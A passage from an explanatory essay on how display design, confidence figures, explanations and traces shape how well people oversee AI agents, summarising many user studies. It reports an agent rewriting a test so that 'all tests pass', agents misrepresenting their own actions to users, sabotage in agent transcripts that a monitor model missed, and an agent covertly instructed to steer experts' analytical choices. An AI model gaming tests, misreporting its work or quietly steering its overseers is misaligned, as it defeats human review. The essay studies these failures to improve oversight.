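Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John (2005) described a related mistake they called naive realism. People tend to prefer displays that look like the real world, such as detailed three-dimensional scenes, even for tasks they do better with a simpler display. A realistic scene feels easy to take in, so people overestimate how much they have taken in.

For agents, the nearest equivalent may be a live replay of the agent's screen, in which the cursor moves and text appears as if typed. A reviewer could watch one and feel they had supervised the work, yet still not know which test the agent had changed. This is speculation, although *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that the speed at which an AI writing tool's text appeared changed how people judged its quality and trustworthiness.

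Technical training doesn't reliably protect people from persuasive displays. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, which draw charts of how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people tend to take such charts at face value, especially those from widely used tools, and that someone who has spent a long time building a model may accept a chart because it fits what they already believed. A developer who wants to release a feature has a similar motive to accept a green dashboard.

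### The browser padlock

The padlock in a web browser's address bar was a trust badge that billions of people saw every day. Browsers had shown it since the 1990s to indicate that the connection to a website was encrypted. Encryption kept anyone in between from reading or altering the data sent over the connection, but the padlock did not certify who ran the site.

Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), a post by Google's Chrome security team, describes research in which people used the padlock icon to judge whether an online shop was trustworthy. Google had redesigned the icon in 2016 because of such misunderstandings, but only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood what it meant.

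The padlock also became less informative as encryption spread. In 2013, 14% of the million most popular sites supported encrypted connections. By 2023, over 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used them, and so did nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. A padlock that appears on almost all legitimate and phishing pages can't help people tell them apart.

Google announced in May 2023 that it would replace Chrome's padlock with a neutral settings icon. In an earlier trial of a neutral icon, people opened the site's security information and controls more often. Many had never realised they could click the padlock. Chrome kept its warning for unencrypted sites, which are the exception, but no longer marks encrypted sites as secure.

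The padlock was always accurate, just as "all tests pass" was accurate for the session change. People misunderstood what the padlock covered, and they still did after seven years of better design and research, so a tooltip explaining a green badge probably won't help much. If nearly every run passes its tests, a reviewer also learns very little from a badge for passing, and it may be better to show only the failures.

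Removing a badge is also risky, because people can take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong, as they seem to have done in Skitka's flight simulator. Google's post came out before the new icon launched, so it contains no evidence on whether fewer people then fell for phishing sites.

### Polish that helps and polish that reassures

The closest studies of AI systems either changed something other than how polished the display looked or didn't compare displays. Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, found that visual design affects how much people trust machine-learning models and how biased the models seem, but those models were not agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned agent trace helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The redesign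 changed the trace's content as well as its appearance.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's mistakes. The 36 people in their main study readily noticed faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident.

In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried a system of AI agents for reviewing research literature and gave it good usability ratings. After a short session, 35% reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further checking. The study didn't include a less usable version, so it can't show that usability caused the trust.

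Legible type and sensible grouping can help a reviewer find a problem, and colour is useful if it marks something that matters. A shield icon or a smooth animation may only reassure the reviewer. The same redesign can do both, so a test has to measure the two effects separately.

One way is to build four versions of a dashboard with identical contents. Two have a plain finish and two a polished one. One version of each lists the files in alphabetical order, and the other puts any test the agent has changed at the top. Reviewers then judge 100 bad runs and 100 good ones. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

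| Finish | Order of files | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Alphabetical | 50 | 20 |
| Polished | Alphabetical | 40 | 14 |
| Plain | Changed tests first | 70 | 20 |
| Polished | Changed tests first | 60 | 14 |

Here the polished finish only makes reviewers more willing to approve runs. They flag fewer bad runs and fewer good ones, and by the standard measure their sensitivity hardly changes. Putting changed tests first does improve sensitivity, because reviewers catch 20 more bad runs with no extra false alarms. The polished finish would be worth having if it had also helped reviewers flag more bad runs without more false alarms, perhaps by making the display easier to read.

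A survey could easily miss the difference, because reviewers might say they liked and trusted both changes. Each reviewer should see only one version, since anyone who sees the plain and polished screens side by side will start judging their looks, as Song and colleagues' participants did. The bad runs need to include silent failures like the session change, because if a red cross marks every bad run, reviewers will probably catch most of them with either version.

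## What happens when reviewers see verdicts, confidence figures or evidence

Two equally polished dashboards can show a reviewer different kinds of information. A verdict is the AI's conclusion, a confidence figure is its estimate of how likely that conclusion is to be right, and evidence is the material behind the conclusion. The colleague who approved the session change saw a verdict (the green badge) and a number, but no evidence. Researchers have compared these mostly in fact-checking, quizzes and prediction tasks, so applying the results to agents is again an inference.

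### Ten groups checking the same facts

The most useful of these experiments kept the task the same and changed only what people saw. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled the sentences, so the researchers could mark each judgment right or wrong.

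An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by splitting each one into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations and reasoning about each claim before giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict as its confidence. This figure was fairly well calibrated. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone averaged 75.1%.

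The comparison of displays covers the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and where it was right only 60.5% of the time. A person would review these cases if the AI settled the easy ones itself, much as an automatic check on a coding agent might send only the doubtful commands to a reviewer.

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, from search results alone to everything, including the confidence figure. The researchers warned all nine groups that the AI could be wrong. Three of the ten groups show the main pattern:

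| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(A caption in the paper puts the first group's overall accuracy at 69.3%, but only the appendix's 67.3% fits the other two columns. The 45% follows from the rest of its row.)

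The display of search results with quotations was the only one that significantly raised overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the AI was right and caused no detectable drop when the AI was wrong. With reasoning and verdicts added, people did even better when the AI was right but much worse when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Search results without the selected quotations made no detectable difference. Neither did a "debate" display, which put two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts side by side. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and people may have ignored it.

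The result for evidence is encouraging, but not conclusive. Its p-value was .023, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the display had no effect. But the researchers compared nine displays with the same unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test could be as high as 37%.

It is also unclear to what extent the quotations were wrong when the verdict was. Jain and colleagues point out that an AI can find the right page and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. The experiment therefore shows that people could cope with evidence from an AI that had reached a wrong verdict, but not that they could cope with false or incomplete evidence.

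Which display is best also depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table held for a more accurate AI, showing verdicts would work better than showing only evidence once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting every verdict without checking it would work better than either. The exact thresholds would shift, because people also do better on easier sentences. Judged on average accuracy alone, showing a person the verdict and then asking for their judgment makes sense only in that narrow range. But companies mostly have people review agents to catch the exceptions, and for that the last column of the table matters most.

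### What made people follow wrong verdicts

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence figure did significantly worse than unaided people (p = .042), while those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. The confidence figure may be responsible, but these comparisons don't establish that.

The study doesn't show that a verdict with a confidence figure had a different effect from a verdict alone. Only the former had a statistically significant effect, but nearly identical results can fall on either side of the usual .05 cut-off. On the study's statistical scale, the estimated harm was 0.356 for the verdict with a confidence figure and up to 0.343 for the displays that didn't reach significance, which included the verdict alone. To show that the confidence figure caused the harm, a study would have to compare the two displays directly, probably with far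 more people.

The evidence against combining a verdict with the AI's reasoning is much stronger. Both displays that combined them, one with a confidence figure and one without, made people worse at judging the sentences the AI got wrong (p < .001 for each).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the harm. In an extra experiment, the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided people did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but people who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Busse and colleagues, however, found that money made people click through fewer genuine security warnings. A bonus may therefore help when people aren't reading, but not when they have read a convincing argument for the wrong answer.

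People also took longer over each sentence with any kind of help than without it, and they took longest with search results alone. This is a problem for anyone who wants a display to make reviewing both faster and better. The evidence display improved judgment, perhaps partly because it gave people more to read and left the conclusion to them.

### The same help after practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of people, many of whom now had practice at the task. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the accuracy with the evidence display in the earlier round. Showing evidence now made no detectable difference. Showing the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

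A plausible reason is that practised people could already find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations helped them little, but its conclusions could still mislead them. However, people could take part in more than one of these later experiments, so the groups were less separate than in the earlier ones.

The people who review agents do it every week, so a company might test a dashboard on new reviewers, find that it helps, and keep using it long after it has started to do harm.

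Practice also makes the study's most impressive figure harder to interpret. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people with the evidence display decided the rest by majority vote. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same arrangement with unaided people. But many of the people with evidence had taken part before, while the unaided votes came from the first round, so practice may explain some of the two-point difference between aided and unaided people.

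### Why an accurate confidence figure may not help

If a score of 90 means a 90% chance of success, a reviewer should be able to rely on the AI when the score is high and on their own judgment when it is low. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this idea with 72 people, who predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's.

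The confidence figures were well calibrated, and people used them sensibly. They switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the figures they switched about equally often whatever its confidence. But seeing the figures didn't make their final answers more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI and the people had trouble with the same cases. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to switch. When it was unsure, their own answers were no better than the AI's. With only nine people in each version, the experiment could have missed a small improvement, but the explanation makes sense.

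Suppose an AI judges 80% of an agent's runs correctly 95% of the time and the other 20%, which are harder, correctly 60% of the time. Its confidence figures reflect this exactly. Overall, it is right 88% of the time:

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88

A reviewer who is right about 55% of the hard runs can't improve on this, because taking over when confidence is low replaces a 60% chance of being right with a 55% chance. A reviewer who is right about 75% of them raises the total to 91%:

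0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91

The figures are equally accurate in both cases but useful only to the second reviewer. The DeepMind experiment resembles the second case. On the 280 difficult sentences, a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which is why dividing the work between them helped.

A calibrated score can also lead to bad decisions when reviewers combine it with what they already believe. Suppose that 80% of the runs scoring 80 turn out well. Half of the runs with this score are short, tidy changes that reviewers feel sure about, but only 70% of those turn out well. The other half are long and messy, and 90% of those turn out well. The score is calibrated on average, but a reviewer who sensibly combines it with their own impression will approve the tidy changes and send back the messy ones, even though the messy ones turn out well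 more often.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. In the three main groups, the AI's estimate was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers influenced which cards people saw so that, in one group, people's own confidence fitted badly with the AI's.

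People in the badly fitting group were at least 15 percentage points less likely to correct a first guess that was wrong for the pile. The researchers then adjusted the AI's figures to account for how confident earlier players had been, and people's final guesses improved by about two points. Applying this to a trust score would mean checking its calibration separately for the runs reviewers feel sure about and the runs they doubt. The experiment used a simple game, though, and nobody seems to have tried this with reviewers of agents.

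Inaccurate confidence figures sometimes help people more than accurate ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people saw probabilities from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. The version of those probabilities that best taught people not to be overconfident in their own estimates was too cautious for such an accurate AI. However, that experiment was about learning, and a product that deliberately misstated its confidence would be hard to justify to reviewers.

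All this assumes that the confidence figure contains some information. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini judge whether AI assistants were behaving suspiciously in 306 transcripts. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right judgments from its wrong ones, a problem that recalibrating the figures can't fix.

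The problem was worst on 106 records of agents carrying out office tasks, most of which included successful sabotage. GPT-5-mini judged only 59.4% of these records correctly, but its confidence stayed high. Calling every record suspicious would have been right 67% of the time. Judging these records is closer to the work of reviewing agents than fact-checking is, so the result suggests that confidence figures may be least useful where a reviewer most needs a warning. GPT-5-mini is a small model, though, and stronger ones may do better.

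### Explanations and the strength of the AI

An explanation with real content should be more useful than the "placebic" ones in the diet-app experiment, because a reviewer can notice when it doesn't make sense. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people.

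People helped by the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the AI's recommendation didn't improve results significantly more than showing its confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small. The reasoning in the DeepMind experiment had much the same effect.

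Bansal and colleagues also noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helping, the AI was much more accurate than the people. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even a persuasive but uninformative explanation. To find out whether an explanation improves people's judgment, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

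*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

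Who was better at the task did matter. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same set-up, people classified about 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI about 73%, and the two together about 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a useful display may mainly require a reviewer who understands the work.

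Explanations seem to help more in a later analysis of studies with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI explained itself (*p* = .002).

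Newer explanations may be better, but because this comparison is with people working alone, the larger gain could also come from people accepting more answers from a strong AI, as in the hotel studies. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. The result justifies new experiments on explanations, but it doesn't overturn the finding that explanations can make people follow wrong answers.

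### Two answers instead of one

If people tend to accept a single verdict, showing them a second possibility might make them reconsider. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They recruited 46 people without specialist knowledge and compared results on 122 questions where the model's confidence was low. The questions covered reading, science, factual research and deception.

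People's accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3% with assistance, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points where that answer was wrong, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = .213).

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on the second group of questions than they had without help. Showing two answers looks safer in this respect than the DeepMind display with reasoning and verdicts, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Disappointingly, the second answer did little to help people when the first was wrong. They tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

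The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people one specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. Reading a long trace is also tedious, so reviewers shown two possible verdicts might do the same. The display might be more useful if it replaced the second verdict with a specific place to look, such as the test file the agent changed.

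### Quiz players who relied on AI well

Not everyone handles AI advice badly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI teammates. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

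The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. When the players' first answer was right, they switched to a wrong one from an AI 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI.

The 1.7% slightly understates how easily the players were misled, because it covers all the questions they had answered correctly, including those where an AI agreed with them and gave them no reason to change. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, the players abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. They also tended to keep a wrong answer that one AI supported, failing to switch 64.5% of the time when the other AI had the right one.

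Even so, they did much better than most people in the other experiments. They knew the subject, committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and discussed the choice with teammates. They could compare two AIs, and they learned over several rounds which ones to trust. Gor and colleagues didn't vary these conditions, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Few people who review agents have all these advantages. A reviewer usually works alone and sees the score first, and may never find out whether an approved run caused problems.

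The confidence figures had very little to do with the players' success. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed only 2.2% of revisions to the figures, compared with 54.8% to agreement between the two AIs. Of the revisions guided by the figures, 52.3% were right. Each AI produced its figure differently, so a 93 from one and an 87 from another weren't comparable. Dashboards that show scores from several vendors have the same problem.

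When explanations pointed to specific clues in the question, players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. This fits the DeepMind result, since people in both studies did well when they had something they could check. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

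Reviewers of agents could easily make the same mistake. In the DeepMind experiment, a program checked that every quotation came word for word from the search results. A summary of an agent's run may have no such check, and even an exact quotation, such as "all tests pass", can leave out what matters. For the session change, the colleague needed to see the old version of the test beside the new one.

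## How people miss errors in agents' traces and reports

Comparing the rewritten test with the original would have exposed the problem with the session change, but only someone who already suspected the test would have compared them. In the fact-checking and quiz experiments, people judged one sentence or question at a time, and each had a known answer. An agent's run has many steps and often no single right answer, and the agent often writes the summary at the top itself.

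### Why a run is harder to check than a prediction

A long run gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Roughly two runs in five contain at least one wrong step, though the agent may repair some of these errors. If just one of the 50 steps is wrong, a reviewer who opens five steps at random has a one in ten chance of seeing it.

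Many tasks also leave details unspecified, so the agent has to make assumptions. Someone who asks how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium may not say whether the family lives in the state or would visit at weekends, and both can change the price. The agent's answer can then follow correctly from an assumption that is wrong for this family.

A radiologist who doubts an AI's verdict can look at the mammogram, which the AI didn't make. A trace is a less independent source because it mixes automatic records, such as logs of the commands an agent ran, with plans, explanations and summaries that the agent wrote. The agent's prose is much easier to read than the command logs, so a hurried reviewer will probably read mostly the prose.

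### What people missed in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking a web agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, is a research system that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its interface shows the plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

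In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, just over half of the results were wrong:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to a shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside the state. Two people noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

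People found the trace long and repetitive. Most wanted to do something else while the agent ran, but had trouble working out what it had done when they came back. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. People didn't always check even when they were suspicious. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted the agent anyway.

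Some people also changed their minds about what they wanted. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Others added items to their order after seeing the menu. The researchers had to adjust their definition of a correct result for each person, because a fixed answer key could not account for these changes.

### A process that looks reasonable

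The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers that people caught | Average time per task |
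|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

These differences are only suggestive, because each design had its own set of tasks. The errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find, and people also spent longer on the specification.

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One person thought they "could follow a similar process as it did". But an agent can visit the right website, take sensible steps in a sensible order, and still misread a price. The flowchart showed the overall process most clearly, and people caught the fewest errors with it.

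Hiding the process didn't work well either. People using the specification felt they had lost the context and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

Other people accepted wrong answers because the display contained supporting evidence. One wrote that the display covered "all the criteria that I can think of". Evidence displays helped people in the fact-checking experiment, where each claim was already on the page. In this study, reviewers also had to think of criteria that the display had left out.

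### What the redesigned trace changed

For the final test, the researchers built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half with Magentic-UI's original layout and half with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

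| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and averages in the paper.)

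People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the original. Overall accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the original display. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident in their answer with the new display (Hedges' *g* = 0.85).

With only twelve participants, the study can't settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the time taken to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so although participants found errors faster with the new display, the difference could be due to chance.

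The interval for the effect on confidence in missed errors is 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The estimate is based on 11 missed errors with each display and is one of nine effects the researchers calculated. This is a good reason to run a larger study, but it is too little evidence to show that such displays generally cause false confidence.

If the result holds up, the problem is worse than the average suggests. With the original display, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but that gap disappeared with the new display. Reviewers' confidence would then no longer have helped a team decide which approvals to recheck.

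The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be part of the explanation. They prepared the ticks by hand from the trace, so a requirement had a green tick whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it was not. The new display made the agent's account much easier to follow, but it added no independent evidence that the account was true. People could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference in accuracy. They would be less likely to redo the task at work.

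### Checks that could not reveal the defect

People are often unaware that they have checked too little. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it properly. Some had done so knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others had realised only later, when something visibly went wrong. Interviewees can't report lapses they never discovered, so the researchers then ran an experiment in which they planted defects.

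Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the supplied checks. For example, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they left a defect in place as when they fixed it.

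Few of them had skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how each of the 43 defects got through:

| How far the person's checking went | Defects left in place |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Also made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
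| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what the code might get wrong. A company that measured oversight by how often reviewers ran extra tests would have rated most of these people highly.

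People seemed able to tell when they had checked more than usual, but not whether they had checked enough. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated the thoroughness of their checking almost one point higher (out of five) for the one they fixed. They also spent longer on tasks where they spotted the defect, 10.8 minutes rather than 5.8, though they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

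Knowing the programming language helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed people how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, perhaps partly through practice, while their average confidence barely changed. A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the real drop could be much smaller.

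The overall figure of 28 out of 71 depends heavily on which defects were chosen, since people fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. The tasks were also short, and some people said they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with the help of an agent. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them may explain some of these results.

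### When the agent's own account is false

Errors are harder to catch when an agent gives a false account of its actions, as agents sometimes have. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. A language model sorted the complaints into 23 categories. Of the 6,623 reported failures, 17.3% involved an agent misrepresenting something to its user, and 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting its own actions.

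These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport. People post about unusual or annoying experiences, and they can't complain about a false report they believed. The language model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. The kinds they rated more serious were generally those they rated less noticeable (rank correlation −0.61). False reports about the agent's actions were among the failures they rated both serious and hard to notice.

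The survey measured what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they would actually notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than others did, but that could be because only those who noticed the failure knew they had experienced it.

People also often fail to recall errors they have experienced. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, for instance, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. A manager who asks reviewers how often an agent has misled them will therefore probably get too low an answer, even from honest, experienced reviewers.

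### Watching a web agent

A reviewer can also reach a good result without noticing the danger. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied manipulative website designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one such design. Twenty-two participants did eight tasks themselves and, for another eight, watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator. While watching, they could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it continue, or reject them by skipping it.

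On 10 of the 16 websites, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. (The paper's text claims an improvement on 14, but its detailed results show ties on four of those.) However, people were less likely to report noticing a manipulative design when supervising. The share who answered "no" was 66%, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

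Much of the improvement may be due to the agent. When Operator worked without supervision, it avoided the manipulation on 11 websites and paused to ask the user on the other five. On those five, the person had to decide, and supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on four. With the ticked box, for example, 80% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 33% of people working alone. On a site that misleadingly implied that users had to register, supervisors did worse, at 25% compared with 40%. Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people.

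Supervisors also tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't spotted it. It is a sensible precaution, but someone who needs the task done can't stop every time.

The difference in noticing is small, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six even if every answer were independent. People's comments afterwards make the difference more believable. Four admitted they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Another said, "I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and decided they would have picked a different product.

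### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The clearest evidence that an agent can shape an expert's conclusions comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's programme of advice to farms. Each analyst worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

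Along the way, they had to make four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them along with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
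| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

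On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have agreed with a coin flip about half the time. The researchers had registered four effects to estimate:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical choices | 72 percentage points | below .001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | .069 |
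| Recommending something at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | .110 |
| Switching after already taking a side | 53 points | below .001 |

Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

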